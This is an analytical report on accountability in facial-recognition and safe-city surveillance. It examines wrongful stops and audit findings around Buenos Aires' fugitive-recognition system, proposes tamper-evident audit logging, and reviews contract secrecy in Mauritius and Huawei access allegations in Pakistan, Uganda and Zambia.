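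The false-match rate can also differ between groups of people. In the lawsuit over the SRFP, the Argentine human-rights organisation CELS argued that the technology makes more mistakes with women and darker-skinned people. The appeal court ruled that the city could not switch the system back on until an investigation had examined whether it affected some groups more than others, according to Canal Abierto's *Revés judicial para el Gran Hermano porteño* (2023).

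Laboratory tests don't measure errors in the watchlist, because the tester knows whose face is in each picture. Police have to rely on whoever compiled the list. In Buenos Aires, most of the documented mistakes came from the list.

### Six days for a wrong number

*The Twisted Eye in the Sky Over Buenos Aires* (Rainforest Journalism Fund, 2023) reports that police stopped Guillermo Ibarrola at the Retiro railway station in Buenos Aires in 2019. They told him that he was wanted for an armed robbery in Bahía Blanca, 600 kilometres away, and could face up to 15 years in prison. He had never been there. He spent six days in a small cell, sleeping on bare concrete, before officers took him to a court in Bahía Blanca. Shortly before he was due to go to jail, a prosecutor noticed that the wanted man was another, slightly older Guillermo Ibarrola. Police had stopped him because somebody had entered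 his identity number instead of the other man's.

The court ruling *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA* (September 2022) shows how this led to an arrest. The digital-rights group ODIA brought the lawsuit, and the ruling came from the Juzgado de 1ra Instancia en lo Contencioso Administrativo y Tributario Nº 4, a trial court that hears cases against the city. The SRFP took its watchlist from CONARC, the national database of arrest warrants, which contains names, identity numbers, offences and courts but no faces. Every morning at seven, the city's computers collected the changes and sent each new identity number to the national civil registry, which returned the official photograph of the person with that number.

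A wrong number in a warrant put an innocent person's photograph on the watchlist, and accurate software made the arrest more likely. "The facial recognition system worked correctly, the database was wrong," Ibarrola told reporters. The later checks were weak because they relied on the same record. An officer in the control room would have seen two pictures of the same man, and an officer at the station would have seen a name and identity number that matched the warrant. To find the mistake, somebody had to check other information, such as the robber's age, and apparently nobody did for six days.

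CONARC had many such errors. Human Rights Watch's *Argentina Child Suspects' Private Data Published Online* (2020) found a three-year-old listed as wanted for aggravated robbery, and several identity numbers attached to one person. In November 2019, the national criminal-records registry, which runs CONARC, acknowledged that some warrants had no identity number and that others had personal details that didn't match the civil registry. The registry told the court that a clean-up in October 2020 reduced the database from 46,000 records to 33,000. The city said it had helped remove minor offences and that 19,000 records remained. Some of the deleted records were therefore not mistakes, but a shorter list would still have reduced false matches by the software.

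The city's Public Defender, an ombudsman who takes up residents' complaints against the authorities, gave the trial court a series of other cases. The ruling describes five, all from 2019:

- On 7 May, police stopped a man at Retiro over a warrant for somebody with a different surname.
- On 31 May, they stopped a woman at Constitución station for about an hour. The warrant was for another person, against whom a court had dropped the case in April.
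- On 25 June, they stopped a man at Callao station over a 2002 armed-robbery case that had his identity number in it by mistake. After an hour on the platform, they took him to a police station, fingerprinted and photographed him, and released him more than three hours after the stop.
- On 10 July, eight officers ran after a woman at Retiro and held her for an hour. A court had reportedly cancelled the warrant, but CONARC still listed it.
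- Another man complained that police had detained him twice over a case that wasn't his. The second time, an alert led officers to him at Constitución and they held him for about two hours. It isn't clear that the cameras played any part in the first stop.

In all five descriptions, the software seems to have correctly recognised the person whose photograph was on the list, but the list was wrong or out of date. Complaints to the Public Defender may over-represent this kind of error, because when the software confuses two faces, an identity card usually clears up the mistake within minutes, and few people would file a complaint about that.

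### Counting the mistakes

According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund article, city officials counted at least 140 database errors besides Ibarrola's that led to police checks or arrests before the system went offline in early 2020. Marcelo D'Alessandro, then the city's security minister, told the reporters that the system had caught almost 1,700 fugitives, including rapists and murderers. If the two groups don't overlap, about 7.6 percent of the combined total were mistakes.

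In the appeal ruling, also titled *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA* (Cámara de Apelaciones en lo CATyRC, Sala I, 2023), CELS cites an official city note from 2019 that lists 1,648 people handed over to the courts and 141 "false positives". If these are separate groups, 7.9 percent of the recorded stops were mistakes. Canal Abierto counts the 141 among the 1,648, which makes the share 8.6 percent.

The real share could be quite different, because the two counts don't measure the same thing. They end at different dates. ODIA took the 1,648 to run to 30 October 2019, but the city later told the court that police had identified and handed over 2,048 people. Officials also counted fugitives caught in one and "checks or arrests" in the other. Police took Ibarrola before a court, so he could appear in both counts. The 140 covers only database errors, so it may leave out strangers whom the software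 flagged and officers released on the spot. Some people held for an hour probably never complained. Pulitzer Center's *How We Investigated Mass Surveillance in Argentina* (2024), the same reporters' account, says that even the victims were reluctant to talk because nobody wanted to take on the city.

ODIA told the court that the system had produced 3,059 alerts by 15 August 2019. It divided the 1,648 arrests by that number and put the system's effectiveness at 53.87 percent. That figure is too high, because the arrests cover eleven more weeks than the alerts. If alerts had continued at the same pace, there would have been about 5,100 by 30 October, and only 32 percent would have ended with a person handed over. If the pace fell, the figure would be between 32 and 53.87 percent.

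None of these is a true precision figure. An alert may lead to no arrest because the software matched a stranger, but also because the warrant had expired or the wanted person got on a train before the police arrived. Even 32 percent is far better than the 4 percent in the worked example. The system averaged about 27 alerts a day, and the city had licences to run it on 300 cameras at once. If each camera scanned only 1,000 faces a day, which is a guess, there was about one alert for every 11,000 faces. A strict threshold would produce a rate like that.

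If the 8 percent is right, police caught roughly twelve fugitives for each recorded mistake. Whether this is a good result depends partly on who the fugitives were. CELS argued that the list included minors and people wanted for minor offences. The trial court also asked the criminal courts what the system had done for them. The ruling sorts the answers of 17 courts. Nine had not used the system, five had no records or relevant data, and three called it useful. These answers may understate its usefulness, since a judge whose fugitive turns up in custody may not know that a camera found him. But D'Alessandro's mention of rapists and murderers doesn't show how many of the 1,700 were wanted for those crimes.

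### What counts as a false positive?

When the trial court asked how many people police had detained because of false alarms, the city's security ministry answered in February 2022 that it had recorded none. It explained that after an alert, an officer delays the person and checks their identity. If the details don't match, the officer reports a false positive to the monitoring centre and tells the person to carry on. The ministry also said there had been no false positives since technical improvements in September 2019. It blamed wrongful apprehensions on data-entry errors in CONARC.

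The ministry's figure of zero depends on how it defines "detained" and "false positive". Someone whom officers stop and then release counts as delayed, not detained. Someone held because of a bad warrant counts as detained, but not as a false positive, because the software matched the right photograph. Under these definitions, Ibarrola's six days in a cell don't count. Yet the city itself reported 141 false positives in a 2019 note quoted by CELS.

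The Public Defender disagreed with the ministry. The office had confirmed cases in which police detained people the courts were not looking for, mostly because of wrong identity numbers. In August 2020, it said that it still could not guarantee that the high rate of errors was gone, and that the system had to be treated as a whole. The director of the criminal-records registry, which was in charge of CONARC, also called wrongful detentions caused by errors in that list "false positives," contrary to the city's definition.

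The trial court sided with the Public Defender. It found that the ministry's answer didn't match reality, and that the city couldn't excuse the risks by pointing to CONARC. It reasoned that the harm came from using the database through the SRFP without the checks the law required, and that the errors in the database would not have violated anyone's rights by themselves. This account of cause and effect is persuasive. Without the cameras, a bad warrant might have gone unnoticed until its victim next had to show police an identity card, but with up to 300 cameras scanning for matches every day, officers were much more likely to find him on his way to work.

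The court's answer to the claim that errors ended in September 2019 is less convincing. It cited statements by the Public Defender in August 2020 and the registry's director in November 2021, but the system had been off since early 2020, so both described a risk rather than new cases. The five cases in the ruling all date from before September 2019. The recorded total stayed near 140 while the number of people handed over rose from 1,648 to 2,048. The published figures can't show whether the improvements worked or the city stopped recording errors.

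### Three kinds of error, and who gets the blame

The simplest way to resolve the dispute is to count every alert on a person who isn't wanted as a false positive, and then identify where the error arose.

A software error occurs when the algorithm matches two different people. The supplier can reduce these errors by improving the algorithm, and the operator can reduce them by raising the threshold for how similar two faces must be to count as a match. In Buenos Aires, the city told the court that the system identifies biometric data rather than resemblance, and has no threshold of identification error. That can't be right, because any such system needs a similarity threshold. The city also said it had bought a licence for a service, did not own the source code, and could not see it because the developer doesn't reveal it, so it was vouching for software it couldn't inspect.

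Even who developed the software is uncertain. Biometric Update's *Problems in Argentina's justice system exacerbated by public facial recognition* says that the Argentine company Danaide installed the system and cites the outlet's own 2020 reporting that the algorithm came from NtechLab, a Russian firm. The city refused to tell the judge who had supplied it. Al Sur's list of foreign sources of surveillance technology in Argentina doesn't include Russia. Someone harmed by a software error would therefore struggle to find out which company made the software.

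A watchlist error occurs when the software correctly recognises a person who shouldn't be on the list. Here the city blamed CONARC's operators and the courts' paperwork. The registry's director blamed clerical errors in the courts, late notice of cancelled warrants, and suspects who gave false details, and said CONARC was only a database for police to consult. The registry had no agreement with the city about the SRFP, and the city's legislature had not formally consulted the registry before passing the law on the system. Each of these statements may well be true. A judge's clerk who mistyped a number had no way of knowing that the system would use it the next morning to identify someone by their face.

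An officer error occurs when a person who could have caught the mistake doesn't. Future of Privacy Forum's *Judge declares Buenos Aires' Fugitive Facial Recognition System Unconstitutional* reports that, according to the criminal-records registry, officers in some detentions failed to check the warrant against the person's identity card or biometrics. The man stopped on 7 May had a different surname from the one on the warrant, which anyone with both documents could have noticed. A city official told the judge that officers always consult the court that issued the warrant and detain nobody unless it tells them to. But if the court's file is wrong and the court checks nothing else, it will confirm the error.

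Ibarrola's case involved at least two of the three kinds. The list was wrong, and the people who handled the case for six days didn't notice. No one is accountable for the arrest as a whole if each body is responsible only for its own step. The trial court held the city responsible for the combined result because the city had chosen to connect the cameras to a database with known faults. The ruling doesn't absolve the courts or the registry, but it puts the duty to check on the city, which can switch the system off.

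### Who made it right?

When the prosecutor discovered the mistake, Ibarrola got his shoelaces back, along with a coffee and a bus ticket home. He later obtained a letter from the judiciary confirming that he is not the man wanted in Bahía Blanca. Neither of the two accounts by reporters who interviewed him mentions compensation or an apology. In the lawsuit over the SRFP, ODIA asked the court to suspend the system and declare its rules unconstitutional, but did not seek damages. It argued that one trial could settle the matter for everybody, except for the proof of harm. People who wanted money for lost hours or days would presumably have to sue separately, while the city, the registry and the courts blamed one another.

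Correcting the records was also difficult. After the stop at Retiro on 7 May, officials wrote to the federal police, the city police and the criminal-records registry to cancel the warrant against the man's identity number. It was still active in CONARC on 5 November, six months later. The warrant that led police to the woman at Constitución was still there after more than three months. The one against the man at Callao was still there after more than two, although officials had again written to have it removed. While the warrants remained, all three people could have been stopped again at any station with a working camera.

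The city could have reduced this risk without waiting for the courts. It could have kept a list of people whom police had already cleared, and told officers to check it before acting on an alert. It could also have compared the name and date of birth on each warrant with the civil registry's record before loading the photograph, and set aside any warrant that didn't match. This comparison would have caught the warrant with the different surname. It might also have caught Ibarrola's, if the warrant gave the older man's date of birth.

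The court-ordered search of the system in 2022 found that it still held the biometric data of at least one person whom police had wrongly stopped, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund article. Ibarrola says his letter gives him a certain sense of security, but he can only show it to officers after they have stopped him.

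## Who can search the data, and can anyone check the searches?

The court-ordered search that found this data was also meant to establish whether the city of Buenos Aires was looking for people who weren't fugitives. To find out, Roberto Gallardo, the first judge in the lawsuit over the SRFP, needed an audit log, which records who searched for whom and when, and what they changed or deleted.

### How the audit came about

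Gallardo visited the police monitoring centre in November 2021. Officials told him that the system had been off since April 2020, that it searched only for people in the CONARC warrant database, and that no one had any discretion over the list. Gastón Navarro, the city's under-secretary for technology, said that nobody could type in an identity number to get a face back. D'Alessandro, then the security minister, said the city had even declined to load the picture of a missing child, although a juvenile judge supported the request.

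Gallardo asked for two lists to test these statements. The first, of people in CONARC, had about 35,000 names when the SRFP started in April 2019 and about 40,000 later. The second, from the civil registry, covered everyone whose data the city's security ministry had requested and had 9,392,372 lines. In April 2022 Gallardo suspended the SRFP and sent the airport police to seize its data from the monitoring centre and the ministry.

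An airport police officer wrote the forensic report, dated 8 July 2022, with two city police officers as technical observers. Both forces signed it, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund article. The airport police answer to the national government and the city police to the mayor, and the two governments were bitter political rivals. The ministry had looked up the country's president and vice president, which gave the national side a motive to find abuse and the city side a motive to deny it, so findings that both forces accepted are more credible than either force's word alone.

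The city still challenged the report, and its highest court soon removed Gallardo from the case for alleged bias. His successor, Elena Liberatori, relied on the report in her September 2022 judgment for the Juzgado de 1ra Instancia en lo Contencioso Administrativo y Tributario Nº 4, quoting it answer by answer. The answers are stronger evidence than her conclusions, some of which go too far.

### Who was in the system

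The SRFP's search engine held 40,689 records of people. The auditors compared two of the city's files with the CONARC lists and counted the identity numbers that weren't in CONARC. They found 7,414 in a file that the city used to fetch photographs and 8,045 in the search engine's table of people. Liberatori added the two figures and concluded that the city had loaded 15,459 people without any request from a court.

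That total is probably too high. The file for fetching photographs fed the search engine, so both are likely to include many of the same people. If all 7,414 are among the 8,045, the correct total is 8,045, about a fifth of the people in the search engine.

Some of the 8,045 may also have been in the SRFP lawfully at first. The justice ministry gave the court two CONARC lists, one from April 2019 and one from when it replied. Someone whose warrant was issued after the first list and cancelled before the second would be on neither. The October 2020 clean-up alone removed 13,000 records from CONARC. By then the city had stopped using the SRFP regularly and may have stopped updating it. Only daily copies of the warrant list could show how many of the 8,045 were never wanted.

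The 84 entries marked "INTERPOL" are harder to explain. None was in CONARC. For 46 of them, the system recorded no other reason for the search, and the other 38 mentioned what might be a court case, not necessarily in Argentina. Photographs carried the watermark of Peru's identity registry. These people may well have been real fugitives, but the city's law allowed it to load records only for people in CONARC or named in a court order. The auditors described these entries as manual, although officials had told Gallardo that manual entry was impossible.

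The auditors also found signs that somebody had permanently deleted 356 records of people and 357 of faces. The system normally uses logical deletion, which marks a record as inactive but keeps it. The auditors inferred the permanent deletions from gaps in the serial numbers that the database assigns to new records. The Rainforest Journalism Fund article adds that the associated log files were also missing, though this isn't in the passages quoted in the judgment.

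Liberatori concluded that the city had searched for 356 people whom nobody could now identify. This is possible, but a gap in the record numbers doesn't show that a real person's record is missing. The auditors found leftovers from the software's development, so some of the missing records could have been tests. In many databases, a failed attempt to add a record also leaves a gap. A proper log would have shown which explanation was right.

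The auditors also couldn't tell who had made the changes. The list of users included generic names such as "Admin", "Testing" and "temporal", which they couldn't link to real people. Seventeen accounts had administrator rights. Liberatori took all 17 to be anonymous, and the Future of Privacy Forum repeats this, but the report as quoted doesn't say so. The Rainforest Journalism Fund article reports at least six accounts without a real identity and doesn't say how many of those were administrators, though one anonymous administrator is enough to make a deletion untraceable.

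The system recorded detections continuously until 22 March 2020 and occasionally until 12 December 2020, eight months after the city said it had switched the system off. The later detections may have been tests, but the auditors couldn't establish their purpose.

### How many people the city looked up

The 9.39 million lines come from the civil registry's records, not the SRFP's. Each lookup returned a person's photograph and the details on their identity card. In April 2023 anti-corruption prosecutors at Argentina's Ministerio Público Fiscal (2023) published an investigation of these lookups that gives different figures. CELS gives another count in its summary of the appeal ruling.

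| Source | Period | Lookups | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry's file for the court, as counted by the auditors | April 2019 to 20 December 2021 | 9,392,372 lines | 7,087,359 |
| Same file with a later addition | April 2019 to 9 March 2022 | about 9.9 million | – |
| CELS | not stated | almost 10 million | 7.5 million |
| Registry's IT director, testifying in May 2022 | life of the agreement | more than 6 million | almost 4 million |
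| Registry's yearly totals for the prosecutors | February 2019 to August 2022 | 18,320,988 | – |

The first three rows are consistent, since CELS seems to have included the later addition. The director said his figure was an estimate. The longer period explains only part of the gap between 9.9 and 18.3 million, because the yearly totals already reach 14.95 million by the end of 2021. The rest may come from how the registry built the court's file. The file listed the number of lookups for each person and the date of the last one, so one line could represent several lookups.

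The number of people looked up matters more than the number of lookups. A city that refreshed 40,000 warrants every day would make more than 14 million lookups a year without looking up anyone who wasn't wanted. But refreshing those warrants could not explain lookups of 7 million different people, about one in six Argentines.

The city must have obtained nearly all of these 7 million records for some purpose other than searching for faces. The auditors compared the registry's file with the search engine's table and reported a difference of 7,049,057 identity numbers. They placed the surplus in the search engine, but it held only 40,689 records, so they must have meant the registry's file. That leaves about 38,300 people in both, or 0.5 percent of those the ministry looked up. The registry's IT director also told the prosecutors that so many photographs would have made the matching software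 unusable. Liberatori was therefore wrong to say that the city had obtained these millions of records for use in the SRFP.

The ministry may have stored the photographs somewhere else. The auditors confirmed that the city had created its own bank of face images, but the SRFP needs such a bank for its watchlist anyway, and the quoted answers don't show that it held millions. The city's agreement with the registry required it to destroy data it no longer needed and to sign a record of the destruction in front of a registry official. The registry told the prosecutors that this had never happened.

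### The minister's explanation

When Gallardo suspended the system, D'Alessandro accused him of serving political interests and insisted that the city looked only for fugitives, according to La Nación's *La justicia obligó al gobierno porteño a suspender el sistema de reconocimiento facial* (2022). In a later interview with the Rainforest Journalism Fund reporters, he described the lookups as ordinary police work, saying that officers check identities in investigations and at the gates of football stadiums, where the Tribuna Segura programme keeps out people with criminal records or warrants. The ministry had looked up Vice President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner 226 times, sometimes at night. He said this was because she was a defendant in many cases and the courts asked the police to confirm her identity. He also said that every login was recorded, so the city could trace who had searched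 for what, and from where.

Part of this is plausible. The agreement with the registry allowed lookups for tasks set by courts and prosecutors, and for preventing and investigating crimes, whereas Liberatori had assumed it allowed lookups only of fugitives. The ministry had also looked up a missing city police officer 92 times, as one would expect in a search for him. But the list also includes judges, journalists, trade unionists, business people and the city's own ombudswoman. The prosecutors found 84 of their colleagues on it. They knew of no public reason for these lookups, but that doesn't prove there was no reason.

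The timing of the lookups is harder to explain. The ministry averaged 233,000 a month in 2019. The number passed 750,000 in March 2020, when Argentina went into lockdown and the SRFP stopped regular work, and reached 1.1 million in April 2021. The prosecutors argued that lookups should have fallen during the lockdown, because the streets were empty and street crime had dropped. Stadium checks can't explain the March 2020 jump. Police may have checked more identities to enforce the lockdown, but the prosecutors don't discuss this possibility.

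The registry's IT director suggested that the ministry might also have been getting addresses so that the city could send out traffic fines, which the agreement didn't cover. He said that a photograph of a rape suspect had leaked to the press, and that the registry had traced it to a lookup made under the agreement after the crime. The prosecutors alleged that these facts could amount to the crime of disclosing secret data, decided to file a complaint, and called for a disciplinary inquiry at the registry.

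The forensic report refutes D'Alessandro's claim of full traceability, at least for the SRFP. The system had anonymous accounts, and the auditors said they lacked the data to trace how people had been added or removed. His statement that nobody is searched by face recognition without a court order also conflicts with the Interpol entries. But the auditors examined the SRFP, not every police computer that could send an identity number to the registry, so they couldn't say whether a stadium steward, a detective or a clerk had looked up the vice president, or why. The ministry could settle the matter by showing a court a complete record of those lookups, if it has one.

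### Missing footage in Mauritius

In Buenos Aires, investigators at least knew which ministry to search. In Mauritius, when the enquiry into Soopramanien Kistnen's death heard that safe-city footage was missing, it wasn't clear who held the data. L'Express set out the conflicting accounts in January 2021:

- Prime Minister Pravind Jugnauth had told parliament in June 2020 that the police controlled the data, and that a deputy commissioner of police was the official data controller.
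- At the enquiry, the police pointed to Mauritius Telecom, the integrator.
- Mauritius Telecom said in December 2020 that the Government Online Centre stored the data. The centre belongs to the National Computer Board, which answers to the communications ministry.

Jean-Claude Bibi, a lawyer, called this a clear contradiction and asked who was really in charge. But all three accounts could be true if the police decide how the footage is used, the phone company runs the network, and the government data centre houses the servers. In that case, each body could still deny responsibility for the loss, and Jugnauth's assurance that only the police would handle the data would be misleading.

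L'Express published its article while the enquiry was sitting, so it reports testimony and official statements, not findings. It doesn't say whether somebody deleted the footage, a routine rule erased it or the cameras never recorded it. A deliberate deletion would be far more serious than a broken camera, but outsiders can't tell them apart without a log. Opposition parties had argued that the government could use the system against its opponents. The missing footage raises a different danger, that those who control a system can withhold evidence an investigation needs.

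### How to build a log that outsiders can check

The most revealing record in Buenos Aires was the civil registry's log of lookups. The city couldn't edit it, because the registry was under a rival government. But the registry had designed the log to identify client organisations, not individual users. It recorded the identity number, sex, time and result of each lookup, along with the ministry's digital certificate and the address of the computer that connected. The certificate was on a server that many other computers could use, so the log could trace a lookup to the ministry but not to the person who made it.

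The name of the person who makes a lookup therefore has to stay attached to it from the officer's screen to the registry. This requires one account per person, no generic accounts, and a separate login for maintenance by the supplier. People who manage the software also shouldn't be able to alter the record of their own actions.

One way to protect that record is to chain the entries together with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if one character changes. If rᵢ is the i-th entry and H the function, the code for that entry is

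hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Each log entry has a code that depends on the one before, so deleting or changing an old entry alters every later code. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate them all. The system therefore has to send the latest code, or better a copy of each entry, to a court or regulator every few minutes. If somebody then deleted 356 records, the court or regulator would still have proof of it. The chain doesn't help if the software lets a user search without creating an entry, so an inspector also has to make test searches and check that they appear in the log.

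The log should record a reason for every search, because a name and a time don't show whether a search was legitimate. The registry's IT director said that his office didn't know the reason for a request and couldn't check it before answering. A case number would have let a court compare the vice president's 226 lookups with its own files. Users can invent reasons, so somebody has to check them, though not many checks are needed. If 2 percent of searches were improper, a random sample of 200 would have a 98 percent chance of including at least one of them.

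Checking the watchlist is easier to automate. Each day, software can list everyone in the search engine who is neither in that day's warrant database nor named in a court order, and that list should be empty. The city has since adopted part of this idea. The Buenos Aires City Government's *Gestión de la Herramienta del Sistema de Identificación de Prófugos (SIP)* (2023) sets out a procedure for the renamed system in which staff update the watchlist daily, mark records as deleted instead of erasing them, and keep daily copies of all the databases. Earlier copies of this kind would have shown how many of the 8,045 people had ever been wanted.

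But the procedure doesn't cover user accounts or outside inspection, and the department that loads the list also checks it. Staff take only the identity number, sex and case from each warrant and compare the number and sex with the civil registry. A warrant with another man's identity number, the error that led to Guillermo Ibarrola's arrest, would pass this check. The procedure also lets police add people to the list by hand if a court orders it and the security secretariat approves. Navarro, who had told Gallardo that manual entry was impossible, approved the procedure.

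Software can also flag unusual volumes. The registry capped each connection at a million lookups a day. A connection running at that limit for 30 days would make about 27 times as many lookups as the ministry made in its busiest month. The registry's staff checked usage daily and noticed nothing odd, although the ministry's monthly lookups had tripled. The registry handled about 2.8 million lookups a day from all over the country, and the ministry accounted for little more than 1 percent of them even at its peak. A useful alarm would compare each client's lookups with its past usage and with the size of its task. Fugitive searches, identity checks and fines should also have separate connections, so that traffic from one doesn't mask a surge in another.

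Liberatori thought such a system shouldn't allow permanent deletion, because it destroys the audit trail. But a person whom the police wrongly put on a watchlist has a good claim to have their face removed permanently. The operator can meet both needs by erasing the photograph and template while keeping a short record of who added the person and why, and who removed them and when. Only inspectors and courts should be able to read this record, because it is itself sensitive.

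Deleting footage after a few weeks, as the Gibraltar police do, protects everyone who walked past, but it can also destroy evidence about a death that did not look suspicious at first. The remedy is a hold, an order that stops deletion for a named place and period. A court, a prosecutor or the family's lawyer should be able to request one, because the police may themselves be under suspicion. The system should log each deletion and whether a rule or a person caused it.

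A bill in Argentina's Cámara de Diputados (2025) would require complete, immutable and auditable records for face recognition, and would stop suppliers from using trade secrecy to block audits. Such records help only if someone checks them. The security ministry's internal auditor told the ombudsman's office that she had played no part in the SRFP's introduction or use. The city cited a certificate under ISO 9001, a general standard for quality management, which doesn't establish that any particular search was lawful. It also cited an audit agreement with the University of La Plata, but it had signed the agreement two years after the launch and gave the court no final report.

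People can check some of these records themselves if the law lets them see who has looked them up. Hours before the Rainforest Journalism Fund article came out, the prosecutors' office told the reporters that the city had requested data on the article's author and photographer. D'Alessandro had said in his interview that the city could trace and explain every request, so the reporters asked the city to explain these.

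## What access and control does the foreign supplier keep?

The supplier, as well as the operator, may be able to reach a system's data. It built the system, usually maintains it and may have engineers on site. The contract should set out what those engineers can do there. In Mauritius, even the state's auditors struggled to see the contracts.

### The Mauritian contracts

The Mauritian police lease their safe-city system from the integrator, Mauritius Telecom. The company is partly state-owned but legally private, which, according to Kasenally, puts it outside public and parliamentary scrutiny. L'Express' *Rapport de l'Audit- Safe City* (2021) quotes the terms of two contracts from the Director of Audit's report for 2019–20. One covers the cameras, traffic surveillance and command centre, and the other covers police radios. Together they cost $465.3 million over 20 years, before tax.

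| Item | Payments | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable advance | once | $13.0 million |
| Cameras and command centre, years 1–7 | $16.6 million a year | $116.2 million |
| Cameras and command centre, years 8–20 | $21.6 million a year | $280.8 million |
| Steel poles for the cameras | $714,000 a year for 12 years, then $95,000 | $9.3 million |
| Radio system | about $2.3 million a year | $46.0 million |

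Without the poles, the contracts total exactly $456 million, the sum that the Institute of Development Studies listed as Mauritian spending on surveillance, so that figure is a 20-year commitment. By June 2020 the police had paid about 760 million rupees, which Kasenally converts to roughly $25 million. The annual fee for the cameras rises by 30 percent in the eighth year. The increase may pay for replacing worn-out equipment, but the auditors don't explain it in their published remarks.

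Huawei seems to have proposed the project. An anonymous insider told Kasenally that the company sent the government an unsolicited bid in 2015, when the police were only discussing an upgrade of their existing cameras. This rests on one source, but the later steps are on the public record. The government announced a pilot project in its 2016–17 budget, and in late 2017 the cabinet decided that the police should contract with Mauritius Telecom. The government avoided competitive tendering through an exemption that the prime minister can grant for national-security purchases.

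Without competing bids, the government had no easy way to tell whether the price was fair. The auditors received no evidence that anyone had checked, according to a passage of their report quoted in *Can an ICAC investigation override the constitutional powers of the Director*, a legal column by Lex in the Mauritius Times.

The constitution gives the auditors access to all government accounts, but the police withheld the leases, citing a confidentiality clause. The clause in the radio lease, which Lex reproduces, bars anyone who receives "Proprietary Information" from passing it to a third party without written permission from an officer of the body that disclosed it. The police could therefore have asked Mauritius Telecom for permission to show the auditors its information. Huawei isn't a party to this lease, and there is no public evidence that it demanded the secrecy. It may still have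 influenced the secrecy terms, since such clauses are common in Chinese-funded projects and the loan agreement is confidential too.

Prime Minister Jugnauth told parliament that the auditors should have asked the Attorney General whether the police could refuse. L'Express had reported that someone did seek the Attorney General's advice, without saying who. Lex objected that the law in question covers doubts about the meaning of legislation, and a lease isn't legislation. Lex also doubted that an Attorney General who belongs to a political party would rule against the government. Finally, Lex argued that the constitution should prevail over a contract. That last point must be right, because otherwise any public body could escape an audit by promising secrecy to a company it pays.

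The secrecy was incomplete, since the auditors learned the payment terms. But they couldn't confirm that the 760 million rupees of payments were valid and accurate. Kasenally says this spending had no payment vouchers or supporting documents. The auditors said only that they hadn't received the documents, which may exist.

### Cameras in use before anyone had tested them

The system was due in June 2019. By 28 January 2021, 2,000 sites were sending footage to the police, but acceptance tests had covered the cameras at only 756 of them. Nobody had confirmed that the cameras at the other 1,200 or more sites did what the contract promised. Only one of the seven smaller command centres was in service.

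The parties had also not agreed service terms for hosting the servers. Such terms normally set how quickly the host must repair a fault, how often it makes backups and what it owes if data disappears. Without them, it is harder to hold anyone responsible for a loss like the footage missing from the Kistnen enquiry, one of the failures that prompted Kanhiya's *Falling short of expectations* (2023).

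The government appointed no consultant to manage the project, so police staff monitored it themselves. The police also have to decide whether Huawei's equipment passes, although a deputy commissioner had praised Huawei in one of the company's promotional videos. An outside engineer would have had less reason to be lenient. The police did have some leverage, because they pay for the lease in instalments. About half of the money budgeted for the project over three years went unspent, which may mean that they held back payments while the work was late. It isn't public whether the contract lets them withhold fees for cameras that fail a test.

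Later audits have added little. According to allAfrica, the Director of Audit's report for 2024–25 called for deep reforms based on transparency and accountability, but this was a general recommendation to the government. The next challenge to the safe-city contracts came in August 2026, when Dev Sunassy, a member of the Linion Moris party, complained to the Financial Crimes Commission about the renewal of the contract for the central software and servers. Le Mauricien's *FCC* reports his allegation, which he attributes to a whistleblower, that two companies bid and the authorities chose the one that cost about 700 million rupees more. The article names neither bidder. A higher bid can be better value, so the price gap alone doesn't show wrongdoing. Investigators would need the tender documents to judge it.

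### The copy of Lahore's system in China

The most detailed allegation that a supplier gained secret access to a safe-city system comes from a Huawei contractor. Business Efficiency Solutions (BES), a small Californian software company, worked with Huawei on its $150 million bid for the Lahore system in 2016. BES sued Huawei in a US federal court in August 2021. *Huawei accused of stealing trade secrets, spying in Pakistan* (2021), a Reuters report published by Daily Sabah, describes the complaint.

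BES said it wrote eight software systems, including one that combined sensitive data from Pakistani government agencies for the police. Huawei allegedly told BES to send its technology to China for testing, and later to install the data-combining system in a Chinese laboratory with full access to the Lahore project's data. BES said it agreed because Huawei threatened to end its contract and withhold payment, and because Huawei said the Pakistani government had approved. The complaint calls the result a back door through which Huawei could view, change and extract data important to Pakistan's national security. BES also accused Huawei of stealing its trade secrets and not paying for some of its software.

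BES described something closer to a second copy of the system, supplied with data from the first, than to a back door, which usually means a hidden way into a system that avoids the normal login. A second copy would be a more serious problem for oversight, because an audit log in Lahore can't record searches that somebody makes on a copy in China.

Huawei confirmed that the copy existed. According to Dawn's *Huawei denies allegations of spying in Pakistan* (2021), the company said the copy was a test version, physically isolated from the customer's live network, so extracting data from that network was impossible. It also said there was no evidence that it had ever put a back door in any product. Huawei attributed the lawsuit to a contract dispute that had been in arbitration in Islamabad since September 2018, and said BES was no longer operating and had no revenue.

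BES had a financial reason to make its accusation as damaging as possible, but Huawei's answer doesn't rule it out. A copy with no connection to Lahore can't pull data from the live network, but an engineer could still load records onto it from a disk. Developers often want real records for testing because invented ones don't contain the same errors. The dispute therefore depends on what data the copy held, which neither company has made public.

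Pakistani officials didn't support the accusation. Kamran Khan, the chief operating officer of the Punjab Safe Cities Authority, told Dawn that the authority's teams were still looking for a breach but had found no evidence of one, and that a third-party audit hadn't either. The authority also imposed a data security check on Huawei, according to Biometric Update's *Huawei smart city projects meet facial recognition block, lawsuit from partner*. These findings are some evidence against the accusation, but investigators in Lahore could look only for suspicious outside connections, not for files on a laboratory computer in China.

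Khan also said that Huawei had access only to the city's cameras and held no other data. He meant this as reassurance, but live video is among the most sensitive data a safe-city system has. The access may have been no more than a maintenance engineer needs. BES said Huawei had claimed that the authority approved the copy, but Khan's reported remarks don't address this. A letter of approval, if there was one, would show that the Pakistani government knew of the arrangement.

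Daily Times identifies the case as *Business Efficiency Solutions LLC v. Huawei Technologies Co*, in the Central District of California. No ruling or settlement appears to be public. Huawei has admitted to a copy in China, but the claim that it held or received Lahore's real data remains an allegation.

### Huawei staff in Uganda and Zambia

A supplier's employees can also give a government help that no contract mentions. In August 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had helped security services in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. In Uganda, security officials told the paper that intelligence officers had failed to read the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a pop star and opposition politician, and turned to Huawei technicians working with the police. The technicians used spyware to open his WhatsApp messages, and the authorities then broke up his plans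 for rallies and arrested him. In Zambia, Huawei employees allegedly helped the government get into the phones and Facebook pages of bloggers who had criticised the president, and locate them.

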